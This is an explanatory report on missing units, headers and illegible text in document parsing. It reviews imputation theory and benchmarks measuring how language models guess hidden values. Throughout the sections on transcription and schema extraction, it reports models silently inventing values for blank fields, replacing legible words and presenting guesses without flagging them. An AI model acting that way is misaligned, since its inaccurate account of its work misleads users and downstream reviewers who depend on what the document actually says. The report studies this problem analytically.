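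Filling in a missing header or unit does not create evidence. Manski, Gmeiner and Tambur (2021), in *Misguided Use of Observed Covariates to Impute Missing Covariates in Conditional Prediction*, stress that an imputation based on observed data contains no information beyond those data. An agent that infers "thousands" from the size of the numbers cannot later cite the completed table as confirmation that the company is small. This mistake is easy to make when one step of a task passes the completed table to the next without recording that the unit was guessed.

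### Why a wrong unit does not average out

Imputation often works tolerably well in surveys because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a statistician estimates the incomes of 100 people, and each estimate is typically off by 5,000 euros, with errors that are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The average of the estimates is typically off by only 500 euros, because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

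A unit applies to the whole table. If the true unit is *k* euros and the agent assumes *j* euros, every amount comes out at *j*/*k* times its true value, and so do the sum and the average. If the agent mistakes millions for thousands, the average of 100 cells is 1,000 times too small. Averaging more cells doesn't reduce the error, because they all depend on the same guess.

Combining many tables may not help either. If 100 companies each print revenue of 6,085, with 82 reporting in thousands of euros and 18 in millions, an agent that assumes thousands throughout is right about 82 of them. But its total is 608.5 million euros, and the true total is about 110 billion. The agent is again off by a factor of 181, because the 18 companies it gets wrong account for nearly all the revenue.

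National statistical offices deal with a similar problem when businesses answer a questionnaire in the wrong unit. Di Zio, Guarnera and Luzi (2005), in *Editing Systematic Unity Measure Errors Through Mixture Modelling*, describe such errors as common in surveys that collect numbers. Istat, Italy's statistical office, classes them as systematic errors, which usually push values in the same direction. It generally handles these with fixed rules based on how they arise.

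Another approach is to look for clusters in the data. Istat has a software tool, based on the method of Di Zio and colleagues, that assigns records to clusters by their probability of belonging to each. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by 1,000 shifts every value by the same distance. If businesses differ from one another by much less than that, those using the wrong unit form a separate cluster. The tool assumes that the values follow a log-normal distribution and that the clusters have the same spread and correlations.

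An agent with a single table from an unfamiliar company has no such population to compare it with. An agent that also has the company's earlier reports, or tables from many similar companies, could use the same idea.

### A number with several possible meanings

The agent still has the digits 6,085, so "coarse" describes the value better than "missing". In *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, Heitjan and Rubin (1991) treat an observation as a set of values that contains the true one. The set has one member if the observation is exact, and includes every possible value if the value is completely missing. Rounded and partly classified data lie in between, and Heitjan and Rubin call all such data coarse.

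If the unit is lost, 6,085 could mean 6,085 euros, 6.085 million or 6.085 billion. If the years are lost instead, the growth rate could be +1.08 or −1.07 percent. The set of possible values describes what the agent knows more accurately than a blank or a single guess.

The idea of a set also helps with rounded figures. The UNECE table gives Yukon's sales as 3 and 4 million dollars, with growth of 45.5 percent. A printed 3 can stand for 2.5 to 3.5, and a printed 4 for 3.5 to 4.5, so growth could be between 0 and 80 percent. An agent that treats the figures as ranges can accept the 45.5 percent even without the footnote.

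Heitjan and Rubin extend the condition for ignoring the missing-data mechanism to coarse data, where we observe only a set that contains the true value. The data must be coarsened at random, meaning that the chance of observing a given set is the same whichever of its possible values is true. The parser that loses 5 percent of "thousands" labels and 20 percent of "millions" labels breaks this condition. The set of candidate units still contains the true one, but the agent can't rank the candidates by its prior alone.

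### Bounds instead of guesses

Manski would rather have analysts report what the data establish without assumptions about the missing values. The usual result is a range, and he calls the approach partial identification. Let *p* be the fraction of cases with observed values. For any outcome that an analyst can average, such as the share of tables in millions,

overall average = *p* × (average of observed cases) + (1 − *p*) × (average of missing cases)

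We can estimate everything in this calculation from the data except the average of the missing outcomes. If outcomes can only lie between 0 and 1, substituting 0 and then 1 for that average gives the lowest and highest possible answers. The width of this range is 1 − *p*, the fraction missing, and collecting more data with the same rate of loss does not narrow it.

In the collection of 1,000 tables, 240 are visibly in millions and 95 have no unit. The share in millions must lie between 24.0 percent, if none of the 95 are in millions, and 33.5 percent, if all of them are. An analyst who assumes that the units are missing at random would report 26.5 percent, the share among the tables that kept their units. The true figure is 30 percent, which is within the range but 3.5 percentage points above the analyst's more precise estimate.

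Ranges can also be too wide to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached answered, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. A lost unit can leave a range that is just as unhelpful, since the company's revenue could be anything from 6,085 euros to 6.085 billion euros.

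An analyst can narrow a range by adding weak assumptions. Dominitz and Manski favour a limit on how far the missing cases may differ from the observed ones. If an analyst assumes that the share of tables in millions differs by at most 20 percentage points between the two groups, the range shrinks to between 24.6 and 28.4 percent. That range no longer contains the true share, because 63 percent of the tables that lost their units are in millions, 37 points more than among the rest. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

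### Does machine learning make the problem worse?

Dominitz and Manski worry that machine learning's usual way of handling missing data "may do more harm than good". They find that published work mostly fills gaps with imputed values and assumes, openly or not, that the data are missing at random. They found no work that used weaker assumptions, which would lead to a range. They also expect people to trust large datasets too much, since such datasets may create the impression that missing data no longer matter.

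Their argument fits silent imputation well, because the agent picks one of several possible answers without stating an assumption the user could question.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Dominitz and Manski reviewed published methods and did not test how often language models guess wrongly or how much harm the guesses do. They acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods. More broadly, they predict from the same review that the current kind of AI will not outdo people at finding credible assumptions.

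Some recent work in machine learning is careful about missing data. The network in *Marformer* returns a probability for each possible value, and Singh and colleagues state which kinds of missingness would make those probabilities wrong. They still assume that values in their training data are missing completely at random, and they say this assumption is unverified for the one real dataset they use.

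### Can background knowledge make a guess credible?

Defenders of imputation reply that the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption becomes more believable as the analyst learns more about each case. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Roderick Little, who attributes to Rubin the view that "with a sufficiently rich set of observed data, MAR is often justified". A language model's training data covers a great deal about companies, accounting and the usual size of figures, so this argument might seem to favour letting the model guess a lost header or unit.

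Manski says that extra information does not generally tend to make data missing at random, and can even have the opposite effect. Most of the information a model has about companies is unrelated to how a parser fails. For example, the fact that a company makes furniture in Denmark doesn't help an agent work out whether a caption was too long for the layout detector.

However, the cause of the loss stops mattering once the remaining evidence determines the unit. Suppose the company with printed revenue of 6,085 has 40,000 employees. Revenue per employee would be about 152 euros if the figure were in thousands of euros, and about 152,000 euros, which is believable, if it were in millions. An agent might reasonably put the odds at 10,000 to 1 in favour of millions. Even if the parser lost the label "thousands" four times as often as "millions", the odds would still be 2,500 to 1.

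Dominitz and Manski could accept this inference, because they ask for either credible assumptions or a different kind of data, and the number of employees is the latter. Their objection applies to guesses that rest only on which unit is more common. A 7 to 3 preference for thousands reverses if the parser loses the label "millions" four times as often as "thousands".

One way to test a guess is therefore to work out how much more often the parser would have to lose one label than another to overturn it. *Nonignorable missing data*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when the cause of the gaps may matter, because the data cannot verify any particular assumption about that cause. In the example with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.18, the parser would have to lose the label "millions" about 4.4 times as often as "thousands". That would be hard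 to rule out without checking the original pages.

Background knowledge works unusually well for recovering lost units because the candidates are often a factor of 1,000 apart. Column headers can be much harder to recover. Suppose a table has two columns of sales growth, one as reported and the other at constant exchange rates, with 4.1 percent in the first and 3.8 percent in the second. If the parser drops the headers, both figures are believable under either label. An agent that knows the company well enough to restore a missing unit may still do little better than chance at deciding which column is which.

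## How accurate are models' guesses at missing values and headers?

Researchers can measure how accurately a model guesses from prior knowledge by hiding a known value, asking the model to fill it in and comparing its answer with the original. Because the model has been asked to guess, these tests don't show whether it would fill a gap unprompted or disclose that it had.

### Well-known data and synthetic data

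*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi and colleagues, March 2026) compared five language models with six other methods on 29 datasets. Twenty were public and covered subjects such as heart disease, credit and school grades. The other nine were synthetic, so the models could not have seen them before. The researchers deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the values, either completely at random (MCAR), with a probability that depended only on observed values (MAR), or with a probability that depended on the deleted values themselves (MNAR). In the MNAR tests, high values were the most likely to be deleted.

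The models received up to 40 rows and 10 columns at a time, with the name of the dataset. The measure of error was

NRMSE = √(average of (guess − true value)²) / (largest value − smallest value)

An NRMSE of 0.2 means that a typical guess misses by about a fifth of the column's range. These are the results for the two best language models and two of the strongest other methods, averaged over the three rates of deletion:

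| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.437 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |

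MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations) goes through the columns in turn, predicting each one's missing values from the other columns. MissForest does the same with collections of decision trees. Gemini and Claude beat both methods on the public data, but MICE beat both models on the synthetic data. The exception was synthetic data with values missing not at random (MNAR), where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. There, all four were practically tied.

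The models' largest lead was on public data with values missing not at random, probably in part because a statistical method can learn only from the values that remain. If high values tend to disappear, the remaining ones are unrepresentative. A language model may have already learned what blood pressure readings usually look like, though this doesn't help with a synthetic column that measures nothing.

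This suggests that an agent will guess better on a standard form than on an internal report full of unexplained codes. But most unfamiliar documents contain more clues than the synthetic data, since even a private sales report uses ordinary words and plausible amounts. The synthetic data may also have favoured MICE, because the software that generated them can create columns by copying or combining others.

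Mangussi and colleagues report no evidence of hallucination by Gemini or Claude, but they counted only invalid output, such as a table with the wrong number of columns, and not wrong numbers in the right cells. Their instructions also banned placeholders such as "NaN" and "?", so a model that followed the instructions had to fill every cell.

### Memorised rows or meaningful names?

The models may have done well on the public data because they had memorised some of it. Mangussi and colleagues chose the datasets by asking Gemini to suggest 20, expecting it to name ones it had probably seen in training.

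In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tested seven other models for signs of such exposure by hiding values and asking the models to choose among five options. They found evidence of exposure for four of eight public datasets. In an older test that asks for whole rows, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 182 of 250 rows from Iris, a famous set of flower measurements. Iris is also one of the datasets on which at least one language model beat every other method in all of Mangussi and colleagues' conditions.

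However, Silvestri and colleagues did not test Gemini or Claude, and they counted a model as exposed if it did significantly better than random guessing, which general knowledge alone might allow. Memory also doesn't guarantee success. The Wisconsin breast cancer data are also widely used, but no language model beat the other methods on them in any condition. Mangussi and colleagues blame the large number of columns, which forced them to split the table into nine batches.

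Removing column names helps to show whether models rely on memorised rows or on what the names mean. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on classifying the rows of six datasets, first with the real names and then with substitutes such as "Column 3" and "Class 1". Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 20 percentage points. Four of the datasets were synthetic or newer than the models, and accuracy on these fell by an average of 19 points. Memorised rows therefore cannot explain most of the drop, which probably comes from losing the meaning of the names.

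Qiu and colleagues hid the class labels and task description as well as the column names, so the drop is not due to missing column names alone. On a dataset with two types of brain tumour, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 89 to 34 percent, worse than a coin toss. It may have found a real pattern and attached it to the wrong class. An agent that reads two years in the wrong order makes a similar mistake.

Names matter less when a model has many examples to learn from. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped build classifiers from 250 labelled rows. Replacing the names of features, categories and classes with codes raised the error rate by only 1.1 points on average over eight datasets. A table in an annual report rarely has 250 rows, and it has no column of correct answers.

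Training can also make a model less dependent on familiar headers. *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy at calculating from tables fell from 99.5 to 83.2 percent when anonymous headers replaced the real ones. After training on anonymous headers, it scored 99.3 percent. Unlike a missing header, though, an anonymous header still distinguishes its column from the others.

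### When a guess must be exactly right

NRMSE penalizes near misses less than large errors, but a year or a unit is either right or wrong, so Liu, He and colleagues (2026) counted only exact matches in *Auto-Fill*. They took 200 tables from each of 11 sources and hid one cell in each. When the models had to answer every time, Gemini 3 Pro got 79 percent right and o3-pro 76 percent.

Gemini was much more accurate when the rest of the table determined the missing cell. In three of the sources, the cell could be worked out from, for example, a sum or a product code that always goes with the same name. Gemini got 94 to 100 percent of the missing cells right in these sources, compared with 66 to 79 percent in the other eight.

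Two of those eight sources were a large company's private files, which the models are unlikely to have seen. Gemini averaged 74 percent on them and 71 percent on the six public sources. Baran, a method that learns only from the table itself, averaged 53 percent on the private files and 28 percent on the public ones. The private tables probably contained more repeated values and other internal clues, and enough of these can make an unfamiliar document easy to repair.

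The models were much worse at identifying which of their guesses were right. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its stated confidence and kept the largest set of top-ranked answers that was still 90 percent correct. The correct answers in that set covered only 38 percent of all cells for Gemini and 56 percent for o3-pro.

Liu and colleagues' system, Auto-Fill, reached 66 percent with three small specialist models. One answers directly from knowledge, one reasons step by step, and one writes code that must calculate the whole column. The third model's confidence score is the share of visible cells that its code reproduces. Auto-Fill converts all three scores into estimated probabilities, then uses the most confident answer or leaves the cell blank.

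Liu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy when filling a cell requires recalling a fact. On Wikipedia tables about well-known facts, reasoning models often did noticeably worse than models that answered directly. The researchers suggest that extra steps create more chances for error and make the model less likely to follow the column's format.

Their detailed results point more to overconfidence. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the reasoning and direct specialists were almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia cells, at 35.5 and 36.5 percent. But when 90 percent of the accepted answers had to be correct, the direct specialist filled 21 percent of the cells and the reasoning specialist filled none, so a long explanation is a poor reason to trust a guess about a fact.

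Small models also often matched the gap to the wrong column, especially in large, wide tables. This error can make the answer completely wrong even if the model has learned the right fact.

No method can reliably fill every gap. Liu and colleagues examined 100 of Auto-Fill's 682 failures with Qwen3-8B and judged 11 of them unrecoverable. In one table, "Talk01" and "Talk02" made "Talk03" the obvious guess, but the real entry was "Thanks00", which no method could have inferred from the table.

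These accuracy figures may be too high for cells that a parser loses. Liu and colleagues chose most of the hidden cells at random, whereas parsers tend to lose particular kinds of content. Their tables also still had column headers, which the models could use when guessing.

### Finding and guessing headers

To restore a lost header, a model must first notice that the table's top row is not a header. *Table Header Recognition Based on Large Language Models* (Okhotin and Dorodnykh, 2025) tested how well eight models could find the header cells in 237 tables from scientific articles. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 80 to 85 percent, depending on the instructions, while a model with 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 30 percent. Newer models would probably do better.

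In Okhotin and Dorodnykh's tests, the models often missed headers below the first row and mistook ordinary text for headers. In one table, Llama 3.3 labelled the names of two blood disorders in the first column as headers. The headers in these tests were present, but if a header were missing, a model might mistake the first row of data for it, and the loss could go unnoticed.

In *Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering*, Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested a system on tables that were actually missing headers. The system answers questions from collections of more than 70,000 tables. To imitate incomplete tables, they took a fifth of the tables derived from two public benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and replaced half of the headers and titles with the word "MASK".

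A module then infers the missing headers. It first uses the cell values to sort the columns into related groups. For example, it might put names, street addresses and cities in one group, and product numbers, prices and dates of sale in another. For each missing header, it gives GPT-4.1 mini only the columns in the same group, with a sample of rows, so that unrelated columns do not interfere with the guess.

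Luo and colleagues compared the guesses with the real headers using BERT-F1, a measure of similarity in meaning. Grouping the columns raised the score from 0.602 to 0.697 on the Spider tables and from 0.602 to 0.652 on the Bird tables. These scores don't measure how many headers were right. Guessing "Revenue 2024" for "Revenue 2025" would probably score high, even though the error would change an answer based on that column.

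The inferred headers were still useful. When the system retrieved three tables for each question, its answers were right this often:

| Headers | Spider tables | Bird tables |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left missing | 42.6% | 28.4% |
| Inferred by the module | 49.0% | 44.3% |
| Real headers restored | 51.9% | 45.2% |

The guesses recovered 69 percent of the possible gain on Spider and 95 percent on Bird. Part of this gain came from finding the right tables, which may require only approximate headers. GPT-4.1 mini may also have seen the benchmarks' original tables in training.

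The module does not mark which headers it guessed. Its instructions specify a complete list of headers in the original order, with no field for confidence. Software that kept a copy of the masked table could still identify the guesses by comparing it with the list.

Sometimes part of a header survives, as when a database shortens a column name to a few letters. *Columbo* (2025), which uses language models to expand such names, found that the models were less accurate on non-public data. Context such as the names of the table and its neighbours improved accuracy, in some cases significantly.

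### What cell values can reveal

Cells can help a model restore a lost label only if they would look different under another label. Otherwise, the model relies on its prior alone. The following table applies this rule to common kinds of structural context. The ratings are judgements, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues measured how well models recover units or footnotes.

| Lost context | Can the cells restore it? | Reason |
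|---|---|---|
| Type of column, such as dates or cities | Usually | The values have a recognisable form |
| Header of a total or a growth rate | Usually | Arithmetic links the column to others |
| Physical unit | Often | A patient's temperature of 37 must be in Celsius |
| Thousands or millions of euros | Sometimes | The size of the company may rule one out |
| Order of two years | Rarely | Revenue can rise or fall |
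| Budgeted or actual figures | Rarely | Both columns contain similar amounts |
| Definition in a footnote | Almost never | The values seldom show what they exclude |

A prior can be right most of the time and still make an agent useless for the question at hand. If revenue rises in 70 percent of cases and an agent always orders unlabeled years to show growth, it will be right 70 percent of the time but will never report a fall in revenue.

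An extra column can let an agent work out the order of the years instead of guessing it. Suppose the invented revenue table also had a column with the values 5.8, −8.1 and 1.1, and the parser lost all the headers. These values match the percentage changes from the second revenue column to the first. The changes in the other direction would be −5.5, 8.8 and −1.1, so the agent can conclude that the first column is the later year. It still can't tell which years the columns cover, or whether the amounts are in thousands or millions.

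## Do models leave unreadable text and blank fields empty?

The accuracy figures in the previous section come from tests in which researchers asked models to guess. In everyday transcription and data entry, though, a model should write nothing for a word it can't read or a field the page leaves blank. Even the best models sometimes write something anyway, usually without marking it as a guess.

### How weak evidence becomes fluent text

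A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the page image and the text it has already written. Pather, Fouché and colleagues explain in *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) that this helps with bad handwriting, because the model can work out an illegible word from its surroundings. The same process also means the model can write a word that isn't on the page.

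In simplified form, the probability of a word is

P(word | image, earlier text) ∝ P(image | word, earlier text) × P(word | earlier text)

The first factor is how well the marks on the page fit the word, and the second is the model's prior. Real models don't calculate the two separately, but the formula shows what happens as the image gets worse.

Suppose a caption says "in millions of euros", but the model's prior favours "thousands" over "millions" by 9 to 1. If the print is sharp, the marks might favour "millions" by 10,000 to 1, and the prior hardly matters. If the word is smudged, the marks might favour "millions" by only 3 to 1. The combined odds are then 3 to 1 for "thousands", so the model most likely writes the wrong unit. The output doesn't show whether the word's probability was 75 percent or 99.9 percent.

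The model could also write "illegible", but it has had little practice in doing so. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trace the problem to training. Training data includes few damaged documents with clear labels, and researchers who fine-tune models to read text generally assume that the page is legible.

### Damaged identity cards and prescriptions

The KIE-HVQA benchmark, built by He and colleagues, tests what models do when part of an answer is unreadable. Its 400 test items include identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers blurred or covered some of the characters a model needs for its answer.

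Under their rule, the model should copy every character that a person could still recognise, even if it is damaged, and replace each unrecognisable character with a space. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" completely hidden, so the correct output is "Beau", two spaces and "ful".

The rule applies even when any reader could complete the word, because it also has to work for an identity number, where two hidden digits have 100 possible values and the context doesn't help to choose between them.

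He and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL to follow the rule. The model generated several answers to each question, and the training reinforced those that scored better than the rest. The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points in accuracy without hallucination, and its performance on standard tasks did not drop significantly. Models can therefore learn to leave out unreadable characters. The size of the gain is weaker evidence about current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the smaller model had trained on similar examples.

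A space is also a weak way to mark missing text, because many programs reduce repeated spaces to one and remove spaces at the end of a line. If spaces replace the fifth and sixth digits of an eight-digit number, it may look like an ordinary number written in two groups. If they replace the last two, it becomes a six-digit number.

### A low error rate can hide invented text

Historical archives are a harder test because the damage is real. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open-source systems on 175 page images from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the documents are typewritten, and the images are noisy black-and-white microfilm scans.

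The usual measure is the character error rate (CER), which is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. These are the results for four of the systems:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
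| Surya-OCR | Specialised vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional text recognition | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional text recognition | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen had by far the lowest median error rate of the four, but its mean was higher than DocTR's because it copied most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. Gardella and colleagues found that models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves, often after a long row of dots. These failures at least raise the error rate.

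Invented text may hardly affect it. Gardella and colleagues define a hallucination as plausible text that the image contradicts or gives no direct evidence for. Reading "e" as "c" on a damaged page is an ordinary recognition error, while adding a word that fits but isn't there is a hallucination. They found both added text and substitutions that changed the meaning, and they warn that names and dates are especially vulnerable because they are harder to infer from context.

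They also saw the influence of priors in smaller changes. Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. When the print was ambiguous, Surya-OCR often chose an English word over a Spanish one.

Gardella and colleagues told models that accepted free-form instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The models were still unreliable, but the error analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often they invented text or used the mark. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded the leading commercial ones.

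A model can even get a lower error rate by inventing text than by marking it unreadable. Suppose that a model can't make out the surname Pérez on a page of 2,000 characters, but the person who prepared the correct transcription could. If the model writes "Gómez", correcting it takes three edits, which add 0.15 percentage points to the error rate. If it writes "[ilegible]", correcting it takes nine edits, which add 0.45 points. A developer who chooses a system by its error rate may therefore end up with one that guesses.

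### Changes to text that is easy to read

A model may also replace legible words. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, tested nine conversion tools on a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report. The tools included both language models and older software.

Gemini Flash 3.5's transcription of about 70,000 words differed from the PDF's embedded text by 3.34 percent. Most of the differences were faults in the embedded text, such as "COvID", which Gemini had read correctly from the page. Only four were changes Gemini made to the text on the page, or about one in 17,500 words. It corrected a typing error and a grammatical error, changed the spelling of an Indigenous place name, and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac".

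The testers had not originally told Gemini to copy the text exactly. When they added that instruction, Gemini made at most two changes in each of five runs, and none of the changes altered a fact. The instruction helped, but four of the five runs still contained a change.

Other tools made more serious changes. Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" three to five times in each of five runs. Marker changed "denturist", a maker of dentures, to "dentist" in all seven runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit each page, changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" in one run and reworded different phrases in other runs.

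Running a tool twice and comparing the outputs would probably reveal Reflow's paraphrases and its wrong highway number, because these vary from run to run. It wouldn't reveal Marker's "dentist", because both runs would contain the same wrong word.

All of these changes happened on clean pages, so the tools can replace a rare word with a common one even when the rare word is clearly legible. The tests don't measure what the tools do with unreadable text. The testers also left out tables, but the tools could change unusual column headers in the same way.

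### Present, null and missing

Many pipelines go beyond transcription. They give the model a schema, which is a fixed list of fields with a name and a type for each, and ask for the matching values in JSON. A schema for invoices might list the supplier, the date, the currency and the total. If no currency appears on the page, the model has to put something in that field or leave it out.

Two unrelated benchmarks that test this kind of work are both called ExtractBench. Contextual AI published one in February 2026, with 35 documents and five schemas, the largest with 369 fields. LlamaIndex published the other in July, with 370 documents of 67 types.

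For the February benchmark, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, distinguish three states of a field. It's *present* if it has a value, *null* if the output explicitly marks it as empty, and *missing* if the output leaves it out altogether. For the July benchmark, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, treat a single missing field as null. The two benchmarks therefore describe the same output differently:

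| On the page | In the output | February benchmark | July benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Field missing | Omission | Wrong, like a null |
| Blank | A value | Hallucination | Wrong |
| Blank | Null | Correct | Correct |
| Blank | Field missing | Distinct from null | Correct, like a null |

Ferguson and colleagues separate omission from hallucination because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination adds false information that later steps may use. In both benchmarks, null can mean a blank field or an unreadable one.

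The headline results of the two benchmarks don't show how often models invented values, because they combine invention with other errors. Ferguson and colleagues report how often the output was valid JSON that fitted the schema, and how many fields were correct. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema. Output that fits a schema can still be mostly wrong. In another subject area, 90 percent of outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent of fields passed.

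Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, but their F1 score for values doesn't separate this error from others. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9 percent on short documents to 27.9 percent on long ones. Commercial models often cut long lists short, so much of that drop probably comes from missing values.

Their scoring also penalises an invented value in a single field exactly as much as an omitted one. This favours guessing when a model can see that a field has an entry but can't read it, because null is certain to be wrong and a guess might be right.

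*ParseBench-2* makes guessing on forms less attractive. Doulcet and colleagues deduct at least 10 points for a wrong value and at least 5 for a missing value whose caption survives. Under these minimum penalties, guessing gives a better expected score than leaving the field empty only if the guess is right more than half the time. The benchmark also includes blank public forms, on which any value a parser enters is invented. They test for invention more cleanly than completed forms do, because a parser can't confuse a blank field with bad handwriting.

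### How often do models fill in blank fields?

Pather and colleagues measured this directly with a South African maternity record, a crowded form with 194 fields. Hospital staff fill it in by hand, often in a hurry, and leave many fields blank. The researchers first tested 17 models on four forms with invented patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, leaving 93 percent of the empty fields empty, and the small open-source model dots.ocr did worst, at 59 percent.

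They then gave nine of the models 49 real forms. In one version of the test, the schema listed the permitted answers for multiple-choice fields, such as "Positive" and "Negative". In the other, it gave only the names of the fields. The table shows how many of the empty fields each model filled in:

| Model | Permitted answers listed | Field names only |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 8% |
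| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 25% |

If 100 of the 194 fields were empty, even GPT 5.4, with its 6 percent rate, would add six false entries to one patient's record. These models are still better at leaving fields blank than at reading the handwriting. On a typical form, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85 percent of all fields right, but only 78 percent of the filled-in ones.

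Listing the permitted answers made almost no difference to how often eight of the nine models filled in fields that should have been left empty. GPT-5 Mini filled in more of them, but it often copied the whole list instead of choosing from it. Many of its extra entries may therefore be copied lists, which are easy to spot, rather than plausible inventions.

The rates may also be too high because of an instruction in the prompt. Among the seven stronger models, hallucination rates were highest for the method of estimating the delivery date, at 100 percent, and family history of diabetes and of tuberculosis, at 98 percent each. Pather and colleagues suggest that models mistook the layout of the delivery-date boxes for a mark. But the prompt told models to write "0" in all of these boxes if they were empty. If the correct answers left them blank, the scoring would have counted a "0" as an invented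 value. These models left about 90 percent of empty fields blank, so rates close to 100 percent suggest that this happened at least sometimes.

Pather and colleagues told the models not to infer missing information. They report that when a model could not interpret a field, it returned a blank, the closest plausible answer or an invented one, without flagging its uncertainty. But the prompt banned comments and explanations, and the schema had no field for doubts, so the models might have flagged some of their guesses if the format had allowed it.

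### When the format demands an answer

If a schema makes a field required and rules out null, a model can't leave the field empty without breaking the format. Many providers offer a structured-output mode that enforces the schema, typically by blocking any token that doesn't fit it.

Suppose a required unit field accepts only "thousands" or "millions". Without this restriction, the model would give null a probability of 90 percent, "thousands" 7 percent and "millions" 3 percent. The software blocks null and rescales the other two to 70 and 30 percent. The output is then most likely "thousands", and it doesn't show that null originally had a probability of 90 percent. This follows from how the method works, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real pipelines.

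Some developers give the model a rule for such cases. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, an Apple benchmark of about 1,800 images with schemas, told models to use the schema's own default for a required value that they could not find. If there was none, they had to use a placeholder:

| Type of required field | Placeholder | Could it pass for a real value? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | # | Rarely |
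| Date | 1 January 1970 | Sometimes |
| Number | 0, or the lowest permitted value | Yes |
| True or false | False | Yes |
| Choice from a list | The first permitted option | Yes |

The last column is a judgement, not part of the benchmark. The same prompt told models never to hallucinate values. Placeholders are useful because they keep the output valid and a program can search for "#", but nobody can tell a placeholder "false" from a real one. If a schema listed the units as "euros, thousands of euros, millions of euros", the rule would turn the invented company's revenue of 6,085 thousand euros into 6,085 euros, just because "euros" comes first in the list.

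Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they prepared the correct answers. A model that filled a gap with the first option therefore got credit, which makes the benchmark unsuitable for measuring silent imputation. The scores also mainly measure how much of the correct answer a model reproduced, so a model could invent fields without losing points.

Feng and colleagues used the benchmark to compare structured-output modes with ordinary prompts, testing six models from OpenAI and Google on about 1,200 examples. All six got fewer fields right in structured-output mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. They suggest that enforcing the format may constrain what the model writes, but they did not measure this. The figures also don't show whether the extra errors were invented values. The placeholder rules could account for part of the difference, if the models saw them only in the ordinary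 prompts.

Retries may add to the pressure to fill in blank fields. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts solar cell measurements from scientific papers. If the output doesn't fit the schema, the system prompts the model again, up to three times, and includes the earlier error messages. When the error is an empty required field, the easiest way for the model to pass is to supply a value. This is an inference from the design, not a measured effect.

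Shabih and colleagues search the original PDF for each extracted number and delete any that the search doesn't find. This should remove most invented measurements, but it can't establish that a number belongs in its field, because a real figure from elsewhere in the paper would also pass. The system checks for misplaced numbers partly by calculating each solar cell's efficiency from its current, voltage and fill factor (a measure of the cell's quality), and discarding the cell if the reported efficiency doesn't match. There is no similar formula for detecting a wrong unit in a column of revenue figures.

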